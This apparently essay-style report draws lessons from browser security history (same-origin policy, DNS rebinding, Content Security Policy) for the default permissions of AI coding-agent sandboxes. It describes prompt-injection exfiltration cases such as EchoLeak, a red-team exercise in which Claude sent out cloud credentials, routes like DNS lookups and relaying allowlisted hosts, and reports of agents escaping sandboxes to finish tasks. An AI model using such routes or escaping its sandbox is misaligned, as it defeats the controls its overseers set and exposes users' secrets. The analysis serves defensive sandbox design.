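# What browser security history implies for the default permissions of AI agent sandboxes

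## Agent sandboxes, browsers and the problem they share

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. The model proposes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model then proposes the next command. A developer might ask the agent to upgrade a library in a private repository (the store of a project's source code and its history) and check that the tests still pass. The agent edits the project's list of required packages, downloads the new versions and runs the tests. The environment, a set of named values that each program inherits from the one that started it, also contains an access token for the company's code host. The developer put the token there months ago to push code. The tests do not need it, but every command the agent runs can read it.

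An agent sandbox limits what code run by an AI agent can read, write and connect to. Its default permissions are what it allows before a user or administrator changes any setting. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) informally surveyed 68 coding-agent users and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox at all. The respondents came from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough signal, but it suggests that many people will go without a protection they have to switch on.

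Web browser designers have faced the same question since 1995, when browsers began running strangers' code beside private data, and they have had time to learn which defaults work.

### Four permissions

The upgrade task involves reading and writing files, reaching the network and using credentials. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), which describes an open-source sandbox, points out that an agent needs the same abilities to do an ordinary job as it needs to do harm.

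The agent has to read the source code, but it doesn't need the developer's SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines) or the folders of other projects. Yet a program started from a terminal can normally read almost everything its user can.

Writing files can be risky even though the developer can inspect the changes afterwards, because some files in a repository are instructions to other programs. Ghosh mentions the workflow files that a code host executes on the next push. Another example is a settings file that the agent loads at startup. A bad line in one of these files runs later, perhaps outside the sandbox. Some sandboxes therefore have protected paths, which are files or directories that stay read-only even though the area around them is writable.

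The sandbox uses the network to download packages and send requests to the model. Traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress, and it is the usual route for exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

Credentials need separate treatment because they give access to systems outside the sandbox. A stolen token works from any computer until somebody revokes it, whereas stealing a source file exposes only that file. One remedy is to keep the real credential out of the sandbox. In Ghosh's design, the agent receives only a placeholder, and a program on the host machine replaces it with the real key only in requests to the service that key belongs to.

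These permissions interact, so a lax rule for one can defeat a strict rule for another. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a compromised agent could send out SSH keys if its network access were unrestricted, and could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access were unrestricted. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) makes a similar division with four safeguards: an isolated environment, a firewall that refuses outgoing connections by default, a gateway between the agent and the production repository, and a vault for credentials.

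### Why the code may be hostile

The developer in the example means well and the model shows no sign of malicious behavior, but the code can still be hostile because neither of them wrote most of it. *Sandlock* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely execute code that no human has reviewed, including scripts from package registries, build steps and plugins.

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published two malicious releases. According to Tafani-Dereeper (2026), they were available for about three hours. Installing either one fetched another package that downloaded and ran a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, advised affected organisations to replace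 code-host tokens, cloud keys and SSH keys, and, for short-lived build jobs, every secret present in the run. An agent doing the upgrade task that night would have exposed the token to the attacker even if it had made no error of judgement.

The Axios attack worked at installation because npm, the JavaScript package manager, ran the install scripts of dependencies automatically. GitHub explains in a review of the past year's attacks that attackers favour installation because they need not wait for anyone to use the package. GitHub reversed the default in a July notice, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). From npm version 12, dependencies' install scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't affect the second half of the task, running the tests, because the tests run the library's own code.

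The other way for an attacker to get in is prompt injection, which is hostile text in a document, page or tool result that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The new library's README or a bug report could contain such text. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its Codex agent, describes a bug report whose instructions lead the agent to send part of the repository's history to an outside server.

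In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection for good by passing values through a channel that the database never interprets as commands. A language model has no such channel. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both instructions and data. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) makes the same point about agents, whose models process tool output through the same mechanism as the user's request.

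Training does help models resist attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the figure was 5 to 6%. Anyone who can publish a web page or a package can make many attempts.

Sometimes the user unknowingly gives the agent a malicious instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that read like routine setup work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues that a model-level defence had little to catch because the request came from the legitimate user.

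An agent can also breach its sandbox without an attacker. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Ghosh cites OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through a path the network filter did not cover.

Prasakis concludes that, in practice, the reason an agent turns hostile does not matter, and assumes an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox. This assumption is pessimistic for most runs and makes the sandbox less convenient. It is useful because a designer can list what the code can reach, whereas nobody can list every way a model might go wrong.

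### What a sandbox separates

The older safeguard was to ask the user for approval, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did for each write, command and network connection. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. A sandbox replaces many of these requests with what Anthropic's *Sandboxing* calls "defined boundaries upfront". The three common kinds of boundary differ in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system, which gives every other program access to files, memory and network connections.

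An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, runs the agent's commands on the user's own machine and kernel. The commands start quickly and can use the developer's usual tools. The kernel separates them from the rest of the machine by enforcing a set of rules about which operations to block.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running processes, so it looks like a separate computer to the programs inside. It still shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape from the container to the host. Some services therefore use gVisor, a substitute kernel that sits between the container and the host's kernel and intercepts the container's requests, which slows programs somewhat.

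A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Hostile code that takes over this kernel must also break the program that simulates the hardware to reach the host. Virtual machines used to start slowly, but stripped-down ones such as Firecracker boot in a few hundred milliseconds or less, fast enough to give each job a fresh one. Prasakis ranks virtual machines above containers but leaves open how they compare with a rule-based system such as Seatbelt, because that depends on the attack.

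All three protect the host from the code, but none of them alone protects what someone has put inside, so they should not be ranked by safety for the upgrade task. A virtual machine that contains the repository, the token and an open network connection would leak the token as easily as a bare laptop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing for agents by what the sandbox contains as well as how it is isolated: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, controlled environment variables, and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them.

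### How traffic leaves

To download a package, a program looks up the registry's address in DNS, the system that turns host names into network addresses, and then connects. Many sandboxes block this direct connection and allow outgoing connections only through an egress proxy, a program that checks and forwards them. The proxy runs outside the sandbox because code inside should not be able to alter the program that checks it.

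The proxy usually works from a domain allowlist, a list of host names the sandbox may contact, and refuses all others. For the upgrade task, the list might hold the package registry and the code host. This is much better than an open network, but allowing a large code host gives access to both the company's private repository and a stranger's account, because they share one host name. Anthropic came to describe an allowlist as a "capability grant", since the code can use every function that a listed host offers, including uploads. Ghosh warns that if a listed host fetches pages on request, it can also relay data to hosts that are not on the list.

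A sandbox that refuses connections but still answers DNS lookups has not closed the network, because a lookup is itself a message that may travel to an outside server. OpenAI's research agent got out this way. Another problem is DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a host name after a security check has accepted the name. Ghosh's sandbox deals with both problems by giving the agent no DNS at all. The host looks up each name once, checks the address, and connects to that same address.

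### The confused deputy

Many of these failures follow a pattern much older than language models. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, and because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the records with debugging output.

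Each rule was reasonable on its own. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and being unable to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is thus a trusted program that is induced to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names a file and carries the permission to use it. The user could then have passed on only the access they already had.

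An agent that reads a stranger's README while holding a developer's token is in the same position as the compiler, except that a compiler can be repaired. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage by means outside the model. The post cites a rule from a public discussion between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would take away the agent's token as soon as it opened the README. Most products don't go that far, but the rule is a useful standard for judging them.

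### The shared problem, and a difference

Browsers and agent sandboxes share the problem of running untrusted code alongside private data when that code needs network access. A web page's scripts run in the same browser that holds the user's bank login, and the web would be of little use if those scripts couldn't connect to any server.

Browsers use the origin, meaning the scheme, host and port of a web address, as the unit of trust. The same-origin policy stops a page from one origin from reading another origin's data, which is possible only because the browser knows which site each script came from. As Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a browser limits each piece of content according to its type and source, regardless of its wording.

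An agent has nothing comparable by default. The developer's request, the README, the package manager's output and the text of a failed test all end up in one context, the running text the model works from. If the model then proposes to send a file somewhere, the sandbox can identify the file and the host, but not whose text led to the proposal. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* concludes that, when an agent operates a browser, this can leave the browser's rule only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

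Browsers also sometimes fail to track sources, so the contrast is easy to overstate. An advertiser's script included in a site runs with the site's authority, and the browser treats what the script writes into the page as the site's content. Iqbal found that on 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard attribution assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Similarly, a third-party package inside a private repository runs as if the project had written it.

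Researchers are trying to give models information about where their input comes from. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) attaches an origin label to each piece of input and changes the model's architecture so that the label limits how much that piece can influence the output. The application still has to assign the labels correctly, and ordinary agents do not have them, so for now protection depends mostly on the sandbox and its defaults.

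Three parts of browser history bear on the default permissions of agent sandboxes. The first is the same-origin policy, along with the related network rule for Java applets. The second is Content Security Policy, a header that a site sends to the browser to specify where its page may load code and other content from. The third is Chromium's use of separate operating-system processes for different sites. The agent systems considered are Claude Code's local sandbox, Codex, two groups of hosted sandboxes, and agents that operate browsers. The hosted groups include code interpreters, services in which a chatbot or agent runs code, often on a user's files. The same questions apply to each browser mechanism and agent system: what the design allowed by default, what its designers assumed, what failed, and what they changed afterwards.

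## The same-origin policy and the Java applet network rule

The same-origin policy evolved piecemeal, as one browser feature after another came to separate websites in the same way. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), a standards document better known as RFC 6454, sets out the policy's principles.

### What counts as an origin

Most web applications consist of many addresses that have to work together, so browsers treat a group of addresses as one party. The addresses in a group share a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port (a number that identifies one service on a machine). The table compares five addresses with `https://example.com/account`.

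| Address | Same origin? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/help` | Yes | The path does not count |
| `https://example.com:443/account` | Yes | 443 is the default port for https |
| `http://example.com/account` | No | Different scheme |
| `https://www.example.com/account` | No | Different host |
| `https://example.com:8443/account` | No | Different port |

The scheme matters because someone who controls the network can alter an unencrypted page. If that page shared an origin with the encrypted version of the site, it could read the encrypted version's data. Barth explains the use of the full host name with the example of a university that hosts students' pages on its main host and a grading application on another, where a student's page should have no access to the grades.

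The university example also shows where the origin is too coarse. All the students' pages share a host and therefore an origin, so a script on one can read the others' data. Barth calls this granularity a "historical artifact". Designers can't easily make it finer later. If a browser grants a privilege to only one page of an origin, the origin's other pages can usually obtain it through that page. An allowlist entry for a large code host is too coarse in the same way.

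### Reading is restricted, sending is not

A page generally cannot read data from another origin unless that origin's server opts in. It can still send requests to any origin, although browsers limit the form of these requests. It can also display images, apply style sheets and run scripts from any origin.

Barth explains that a browser that blocked requests to other origins would stop people from following links. Some early browsers tried to track private data and prevent it from leaving, but their developers found this too hard to implement. A site that wants to limit where its pages connect must still ask for the restriction. One recent way to do so is the Connection Allowlists header, which Google (2026) introduced in Chrome 152.

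Letting a stranger's page send data freely is tolerable in a browser because the page starts with little of the user's data. For example, it cannot send the user's mail if it cannot read that mail on another site. (Browser agents weaken this protection because they read pages from many origins into one context.) Code in an agent sandbox starts with access to the repository and perhaps a token, so the reason for accepting the browser's sending rule does not apply there.

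Even in browsers, the rule leaves room for an attack called cross-site request forgery. Browsers attach a site's cookies, which can keep a user logged in, to requests for that site. For a long time they did so no matter which site had started the request. A hostile page could therefore send a bank a transfer order that carried the user's login cookie. The page couldn't read the bank's reply, but the bank would already have moved the money. The browser acted as a confused deputy, using the customer's authority on behalf of the attacker.

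At first each site had to defend itself, typically by placing a secret value in its own forms that pages from other origins could not read. The SameSite attribute moved this work to the browser, which withholds cookies the site has marked from requests that other sites start. In 2020 Chrome began applying a moderate version of this restriction, called Lax, to cookies whose sites had not chosen a setting. Under Lax, the browser sends the cookie when the user follows a link to the site, but generally not when another site's page loads an image from it or submits a form that changes something. The new default protected sites whose owners had never heard of the attribute, but it also broke some older applications. Google offered companies a policy that kept the legacy behavior, and later planned to remove that policy.

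SameSite doesn't protect a device that doesn't rely on cookies. Many home routers accept instructions from anyone on the home network who knows the password, and many owners never change the default password. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, describes how a hostile site can use a visitor's browser, which is already inside the home network, to change the router's DNS settings and then redirect the household to fake versions of real sites.

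### The applet could only call home

A Java applet was a program that the browser downloaded with a page and ran on the user's machine. Sun Microsystems released Java in mid-1995 as part of its HotJava browser, and Netscape soon added it to version 2.0 of Navigator, the market-leading browser. Applets had a stricter network rule than ordinary pages. By default, an applet could connect only to the host it came from, and Navigator offered users no other setting.

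This connect-back rule resembles a domain allowlist with a single entry. It protected other machines, especially those behind a company's firewall that an applet running on an employee's computer could otherwise reach. It could not keep secrets from the applet's author, who often controlled the one permitted host, so secrecy depended on what the applet could read.

Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) found in *Java Security* that Navigator gave applets no access to files. HotJava asked the user about most file operations, but it let applets read a few locations without asking, including a directory of the user's web pages. HotJava also let applets read every environment variable, and the developer in the upgrade task had left the access token in one. Dean and colleagues wrote that HotJava's file default "should have been less permissive". Sun's next release replaced the environment variables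 with a set of properties, many of which applets could not read.

The researchers considered the connect-back rule itself sound, if sometimes inconvenient. The error was in how Java enforced it. Java looked up all the addresses of the applet's home host and all the addresses of the host it wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists had any address in common. But the applet could name any host, including one in its author's own domain. Java then relied on the author's DNS server for that host's addresses, and the server could return false ones.

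As a result, an applet could reach any machine the user's computer could reach, including machines behind the firewall. Dean and colleagues demonstrated the danger with an applet that exploited an old flaw in mail-server software. Sun and Netscape issued patches. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes security warnings, recommended that users who did not yet have a patch disable applets.

Other leaks needed no forbidden connection. HotJava performed DNS lookups even in its "no network access" mode, which left open the route that OpenAI's research agent took thirty years later. An applet could also use a mail server on its home host, the only host it was allowed to contact, to send email to anyone.

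Dean and colleagues traced part of the problem to how Java made its checks. Programmers had to call the security manager, the component that decided whether to allow an operation, and if they forgot, the operation went ahead. HotJava's developers had omitted this call from the function that accepts incoming connections. The researchers cited the opposite principle, that a dangerous operation should fail unless someone has explicitly granted permission. An egress proxy follows this principle when it is the sandbox's only route to the network.

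### DNS rebinding and pinning

Sun later changed Java's rule so that an applet could connect only to the IP address from which Java had loaded it. The same-origin policy had a similar weakness that was harder to fix. Browsers compare host names to decide whether two resources share an origin, but they connect to IP addresses, and a domain's owner can change the address behind a name at any time.

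In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker's domain name first resolves to the attacker's server, which supplies a page, and later to a machine inside the user's network. Since the name is the same, the browser treats the machine's replies as data from the page's own origin and lets the page read them. Rebinding thus removes the restriction on reading replies, which is what makes it tolerable to let pages send requests freely. Because the attacker owns the name, the attack doesn't require breaking into a DNS server, and signed DNS answers don't prevent it.

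Jackson, Barth and colleagues measured how cheap this was in *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2009, first presented in 2007). On three nights in April 2007, they bought advertising space at 50 cents per thousand views, spending $10 a night. When a browser displayed the advertisement, the advertisement tried, without any click from the user, to fetch a document from a server in the researchers' own laboratory through a flaw in Flash Player, then a common plug-in for animation and video.

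Jackson and colleagues counted 50,951 views, and the attempt succeeded on 30,636 of them (60%), from 27,480 different internet addresses. They calculated that an attacker could temporarily hijack 100,000 addresses for less than $100. The median view lasted 32 seconds, and a quarter lasted more than four minutes, which is enough time to send spam or fake clicks on advertisements. Browsers no longer run Flash, so the success rate does not apply to current browsers. The price still matters because it shows that an attacker did not have to wait for victims to find a hostile site.

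Browsers already had a defence called DNS pinning. After looking up a name, the browser kept using the same address for a fixed period, even if DNS returned a different one. The period ranged from one second in Safari 3 to 30 minutes in Internet Explorer 7. Pinning could make a site less reliable, because it could keep visitors from reaching another server when the first one failed. Some browsers therefore dropped the pin when a connection failed, so an attacker could get around pinning by causing a failure.

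Plug-ins created a larger gap because Java and the browser kept separate records of which address belonged to which name. Even if each pinned addresses perfectly, one could hold the attacker's address while the other held the target's. A shared record would have helped, but browser vendors were reluctant to change the interface that plug-ins depended on.

Strict pinning also interferes with legitimate uses. An employee's laptop may reach a company server at a public address from home and at a private one after joining the company's network. Over one day, Jackson and colleagues tracked 336 host names used by popular sites and found that 42% returned more than one address.

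The fixes took the decision to allow a connection away from the owner of the host name. Adobe changed Flash Player so that a server's permission to connect applied only to the address that had supplied it. Sun made Java check, when it had not fetched the code directly, whether the owner of the destination address had authorised the host name. According to the timeline in Stanford Security Lab's *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2007), the researchers notified vendors on 28 April 2007, Sun released its fix on 3 October, and Adobe released its fix on 3 December.

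Network and server operators could also defend against rebinding. The Stanford team released dnswall, a filter that rejects a DNS answer if it gives a private address for an outside name. A web server can be set to refuse any request that carries a host name other than its own. Somebody has to install these defences, so they are poorly suited to home routers and neglected office printers. *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* (2023), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, treated rebinding as a current problem and described two potential ways round the browser restrictions then in draft.

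### Local Network Access

Those restrictions were part of Google's Private Network Access effort. Chrome 94 had already blocked requests from unencrypted public pages to private networks, according to Google's *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*. Google next planned to have the browser send a preliminary request so that the local device could accept or refuse. It paused this work and replaced it with a prompt to the user.

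Google (2025) announced a new permission, Local Network Access, in June, and Chrome 142 enabled it by default that October. Until then, a public website could send requests to a visitor's printer or to a program on the visitor's own computer without the visitor noticing. Chao, who submitted the proposal for technical review, described the browser as a "confused deputy" with access inside the user's network.

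WICG's draft specification *Local Network Access* divides addresses into three spaces. Loopback addresses refer to the machine itself, local addresses have meaning only within the current network, and public addresses refer to the same destination from any network. A page from a public address needs the user's permission to reach a local or loopback one. If the page arrived without encryption, the browser refuses the request outright.

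The check uses the address the browser actually connected to, so an attacker cannot evade it by switching a name from a public to a local address. The draft exempts an encrypted page's requests to its own origin, but certificate checks prevent the attack there because a router cannot prove that it owns the attacker's domain. Developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, also chose to check the connected address in July 2026. *Classify the real resolved connection IP for Local Network Access on Cocoa* (Gower, 2026) explains that the decision must depend on "what actually got connected to", because an attacker can control the host name through rebinding.

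The first version of Chrome's restriction covered ordinary page requests, and Google has had to extend it to other kinds of connection. Jamf, which sells device-management software, reports that Chrome 146 extended it to WebRTC, which is used for calls and peer-to-peer data. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list WebSocket and WebTransport, two ways of keeping a connection open, for Chrome 147. Chromestatus's *Intent to Extend Experiment* attributes a three-version delay in WebSocket coverage to holidays and "enterprise concerns". Chrome 154, which Google scheduled for 23 September 2026, extended the restriction to Background Fetch, a long-download feature that sites could have used to avoid the check.

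WICG notes that Chromium does not yet enforce the permission when a page from one local server contacts another, or when a site sends the whole window to a local address. The permission also does not prevent rebinding between public servers, so those servers must still check host names themselves.

The prompt protects users less when they approve it routinely. Beyond Identity's instructions and Okta's *Chrome device permissions* both tell users of workplace login software to click "Allow" so that they can sign in. Up to Chrome 144, the prompt Okta's users saw covered access to any device on the local network, although Okta needed to reach only a program on the same computer. Chrome 145 split the permission in two, so the prompt now covers only the access Okta needs. Dean and colleagues warned in 1996 that users who faced repeated security dialogs would stop reading them, and Anthropic's 93%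 approval rate suggests that people supervising agents do the same. A prompt is still better than silent access, but it works best when it is rare and specific.

### Enforcing a name, and protecting what is local

A domain allowlist lists names, but the sandbox has to enforce it on the address actually reached. The safest arrangement is Ghosh's, which looks up each name once, outside the sandbox. If the proxy approves a name and another program then looks it up again, the design repeats the mismatch between browser and plug-in that Jackson and colleagues exploited. An evaluation of Claude Code's local sandbox or Codex should therefore establish whether the check covers the resolved address.

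Local services need a separate rule because they often trust any connection from the same machine or network. A developer's laptop may be running a test database without a password, or a development server that displays unreleased work. The sandbox should refuse loopback and private addresses on the host by default, even when an allowed name resolves to one. If the tests in the upgrade task need the database, the developer can open that one service on that one port, which exposes far less than allowing all local connections.

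## Content Security Policy and the trouble with lists of trusted hosts

The same-origin policy does not protect a site from a hostile script in its own pages. Suppose an online shop displays customers' reviews without removing any markup in them, and one reviewer includes a script. The script runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. Because it arrived as part of the shop's page, it has the shop's origin and can read whatever the shop's own scripts can read. CERT warned about this attack, known as cross-site scripting, in 2000, and programmers still regularly make the mistake that allows it.

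Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the damage from malicious content injected into a web page. Mozilla researchers proposed it in 2010, and Firefox and Chromium shipped experimental versions in 2011. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from the web standards body W3C, presents CSP as an extra layer of defence, so sites should still sanitise what their users submit.

### How a policy works

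A site sends its policy in a header along with the page. The policy consists of directives, most of which list the allowed sources for one type of content:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com;
  img-src 'self' https://images.example.net;
  connect-src 'self' https://api.example.com
```

The keyword `'self'` stands for the page's own origin. The `script-src` directive limits scripts, `img-src` limits images, and `connect-src` limits the connections that scripts open to fetch or send data. `default-src` covers content types that have no directive of their own, such as fonts here.

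Before sending a request, the browser finds the directive for that type of content and compares the address with that directive's list. If no entry matches, the browser blocks the request. The rest of the page still loads, and the browser can report the violation to the site.

| What the page tries to do | Directive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load a script from `cdn.example.com` | `script-src` | Allowed |
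| Load a script from `example.org` | `script-src` | Blocked |
| Show an image from `images.example.net` | `img-src` | Allowed |
| Send data from a script to `example.org` | `connect-src` | Blocked |
| Load a font from `cdn.example.com` | `default-src` | Blocked, because the host is listed only for scripts |

This policy also stops the script in the shop review. When a policy restricts scripts, the browser refuses to run inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, unless the site permits them with the keyword `'unsafe-inline'`.

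CSP's defaults are permissive. A site that sends no CSP header gets no restrictions from it, and a policy without `default-src` leaves open every type of content it does not list. Fifteen years after Mozilla proposed CSP, most sites still did not use it. According to Report URI, which helps sites collect violation reports, the HTTP Archive found CSP on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier.

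### What Google found in 26,011 policies

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two colleagues at Google ran the largest early test of CSP, reported in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016). They used the company's search index to collect policies from about 1.68 million hosts. Many hosts ran the same shop software with the same policy, so removing duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies. The researchers checked these automatically and found that 94.72% would still let an attacker who could insert markup into a page run a script there.

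Most of those failures had little to do with the choice of hosts. Of the 22,425 policies that actively tried to restrict scripts, 87.63% permitted inline scripts without any further check, which removes the protection. About a fifth allowed scripts from any host. The 2,437 strict policies that avoided both errors are a fairer test of host lists. The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of these, which is well below 95% but a poor result for the sites that had taken the most care. Of the same strict policies, 41.65% listed at least one unsafe host.

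A listed host could also serve scripts that let an attacker get around the policy. A site might list a public library host because it needs one library, but the entry allows every script on that host. One of those scripts might be AngularJS, a framework that looks for templates in the page and executes the expressions inside them. An attacker could then insert a template instead of a script, even on a site that had never used AngularJS. Other hosts offered a data service that wraps its reply in a script and lets the requester choose part of that script. Weichselbaum and colleagues found such services on 194,908 domains and AngularJS on 101,330.

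Neither feature was a security flaw on the host that offered it, so the host's owner had no reason to remove it. The owner might not know that other sites' policies depended on the host. Fourteen of the fifteen hosts that sites most often listed for scripts were unsafe, though two were unsafe only in combination with another common setting.

Longer lists were more likely to contain an unsafe host. The researchers described very short lists as "still quite safe", but they could bypass 94.8% of policies that listed 12 hosts, the median number. The true failure rates were probably higher, because an automatic search misses the many bypasses that depend on the individual application.

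CSP's designers had tried to make entries narrower in the second version of the standard by letting a site list a particular directory or file on a host. But browsers stop enforcing the path after a redirect, because enforcing it created a privacy problem. If any listed host redirects visitors to any address they specify, an attacker can use it to reach files outside the listed paths on other listed hosts.

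These percentages do not apply to agent sandboxes, because Weichselbaum and colleagues measured whether a listed host could supply a hostile script, and a sandbox designer also has to worry about whether it could receive stolen data. But the underlying problem is the same, since listing a host to meet a small need allows everything that host offers. A sandbox vendor may even be worse off than a website, because its default list has to suit thousands of customers and so will tend to contain the most popular hosts, nearly all of which were unsafe in the CSP study.

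### Trusting a script instead of a host

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites mark each trusted script individually instead of listing trusted hosts. The server generates a nonce, a random value used only once, and puts it in the policy and on the tag of each trusted script. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value. The shop's malicious reviewer cannot predict the nonce, so the browser does not run the script in the review. For scripts that never change, a site can instead list a hash, a short value computed from the script's content.

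Nonces alone would break many sites, because trusted scripts often load further scripts that lack the nonce. So the researchers proposed a keyword, `'strict-dynamic'`, that extends trust to these further scripts. It also makes the browser ignore any hosts in the script list.

Google had tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. The team began with a host list in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year to keep the application working. The list grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which led to an unsafe data service. After the team switched to nonces and `'strict-dynamic'`, the policy became much shorter and needed no further changes before the paper was published.

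The repair does not help if an attacker can insert text inside a script that already carries the nonce, or can influence the address from which a trusted script loads another one. A host list would have given some protection in the second case.

Sites have slowly adopted nonces. Report URI (2026) examined 170,057 policies in a June 2026 crawl and found nonces in 24.7% of them and `'strict-dynamic'` in 1.6%, but 46.8% still contained `'unsafe-inline'`. In the 2016 study, nonces appeared in 0.92% of policies that restricted scripts directly and `'unsafe-inline'` in 87.26%. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted policies differently. The 46.8% figure also overstates how many policies this setting weakens, because current browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when a policy contains a nonce, and some sites include both to support old browsers.

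An agent sandbox cannot directly copy this repair for its outgoing traffic. Nonces work because the server marks its scripts and the attacker doesn't learn the mark in time to use it. In a sandbox, hostile code may run beside legitimate code and could copy any mark that the legitimate code attaches to its requests. The mark therefore has to stay outside the sandbox, as the real key does in Ghosh's design. Hashes are easier to adapt to sandboxes. A package manager can compare a download with a previously recorded hash and reject an altered package, although this controls only what enters the sandbox.

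### How data gets past the policy

CSP specialists disagreed about whether it should prevent exfiltration. In its 2010 proposal, Mozilla promised that information visitors gave a site would go only to that site and to hosts it had authorised. Others argued that this had never been a goal and that browsers could leak data in too many ways for CSP to block them all. Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld traced the dispute through research papers and mailing lists in *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (2016). The dispute had practical consequences because researchers had built at least two security systems, including one Van Acker worked on, on the assumption that CSP confines data.

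Van Acker and colleagues focused on two features that make browsers faster. DNS prefetching looks up the host names in a page's links before anyone clicks on them, and resource prefetching downloads files that the user may need next. Both send requests out of the browser, and no version of CSP covered DNS lookups.

The researchers loaded test pages in twelve desktop and mobile browsers, under a policy that allowed only the site's own scripts, and watched their own servers for data from the pages. All twelve let data out, but three of them did not support CSP. The nine that supported it could all leak data through DNS lookups, and seven could also leak it through resource prefetching, though some did so only under certain conditions.

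Few sites had a policy strict enough for these gaps to matter. Van Acker and colleagues also visited 879,407 pages on popular domains and found CSP on 31,364. Only 1,322 of those, about 4%, had a policy that would have stopped an ordinary request to an attacker's server.

Even if a policy closed every forgotten channel, data could still leak through the hosts it lists. Many sites allow an analytics service, which counts visits for many customers. An attacker can also become a customer and collect data that a compromised page sends to the service. The policy identifies the company that runs the server but not the account that receives the data.

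Browser developers have since narrowed the gaps. A later change to the CSP specification, *Use "least restrictive" directive instead of prefetch-src*, requires browsers to block a resource prefetch if the default directive blocks the address and no other directive allows it. The newer Connection Allowlists header instead uses one list for all of a page's connections. WICG's *Connection Allowlists* explicitly includes DNS prefetching and WebRTC.

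Mike West, one of CSP's editors, wrote in 2014 that he would prefer not to give up entirely on preventing exfiltration with CSP. But when he later proposed the new header in *Exfiltration mitigation through connection allowlists*, he wrote that CSP is "neither designed to address that problem, nor does it do so in practice". Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that a strict list under the new header can stop users from signing in through an outside identity provider. In a February 2026 review for W3C, Toreini noted that other browser makers had not yet taken a position on the proposal.

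The change from CSP to Connection Allowlists is a reason to control traffic at the boundary of the whole environment. If every new browser feature needs its own directive, somebody will eventually forget one. An egress proxy avoids this problem if all traffic must pass through it, including DNS, which some hosted code interpreters left open.

### Chat windows that relied on a host list

AI assistants made the exfiltration problem more important because they display formatted answers in a browser or a similar window. If an answer includes an image from another server, the window fetches it without a click, and the image's URL can carry private data. A prompt injection can therefore leak data without running any script, so nonces don't prevent this.

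By June 2024, the software developer Simon Willison, who keeps a record of such leaks, had listed ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q among the affected products. GitHub had just fixed the same problem in Copilot Chat for the VS Code editor by blocking images from untrusted domains. Three disclosures in 2025 involved assistants that already had such a restriction.

The first was EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak internal data when it next used that email to answer a question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the content security policy correctly blocked images from unknown hosts. But Microsoft had mistakenly allowed one of its own Teams services, which would fetch content from other addresses on request. The service became a confused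 deputy, carrying the data to a host the policy would have blocked.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the public disclosure followed on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove embedded images and certain links from outside content before Copilot processes it. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media.

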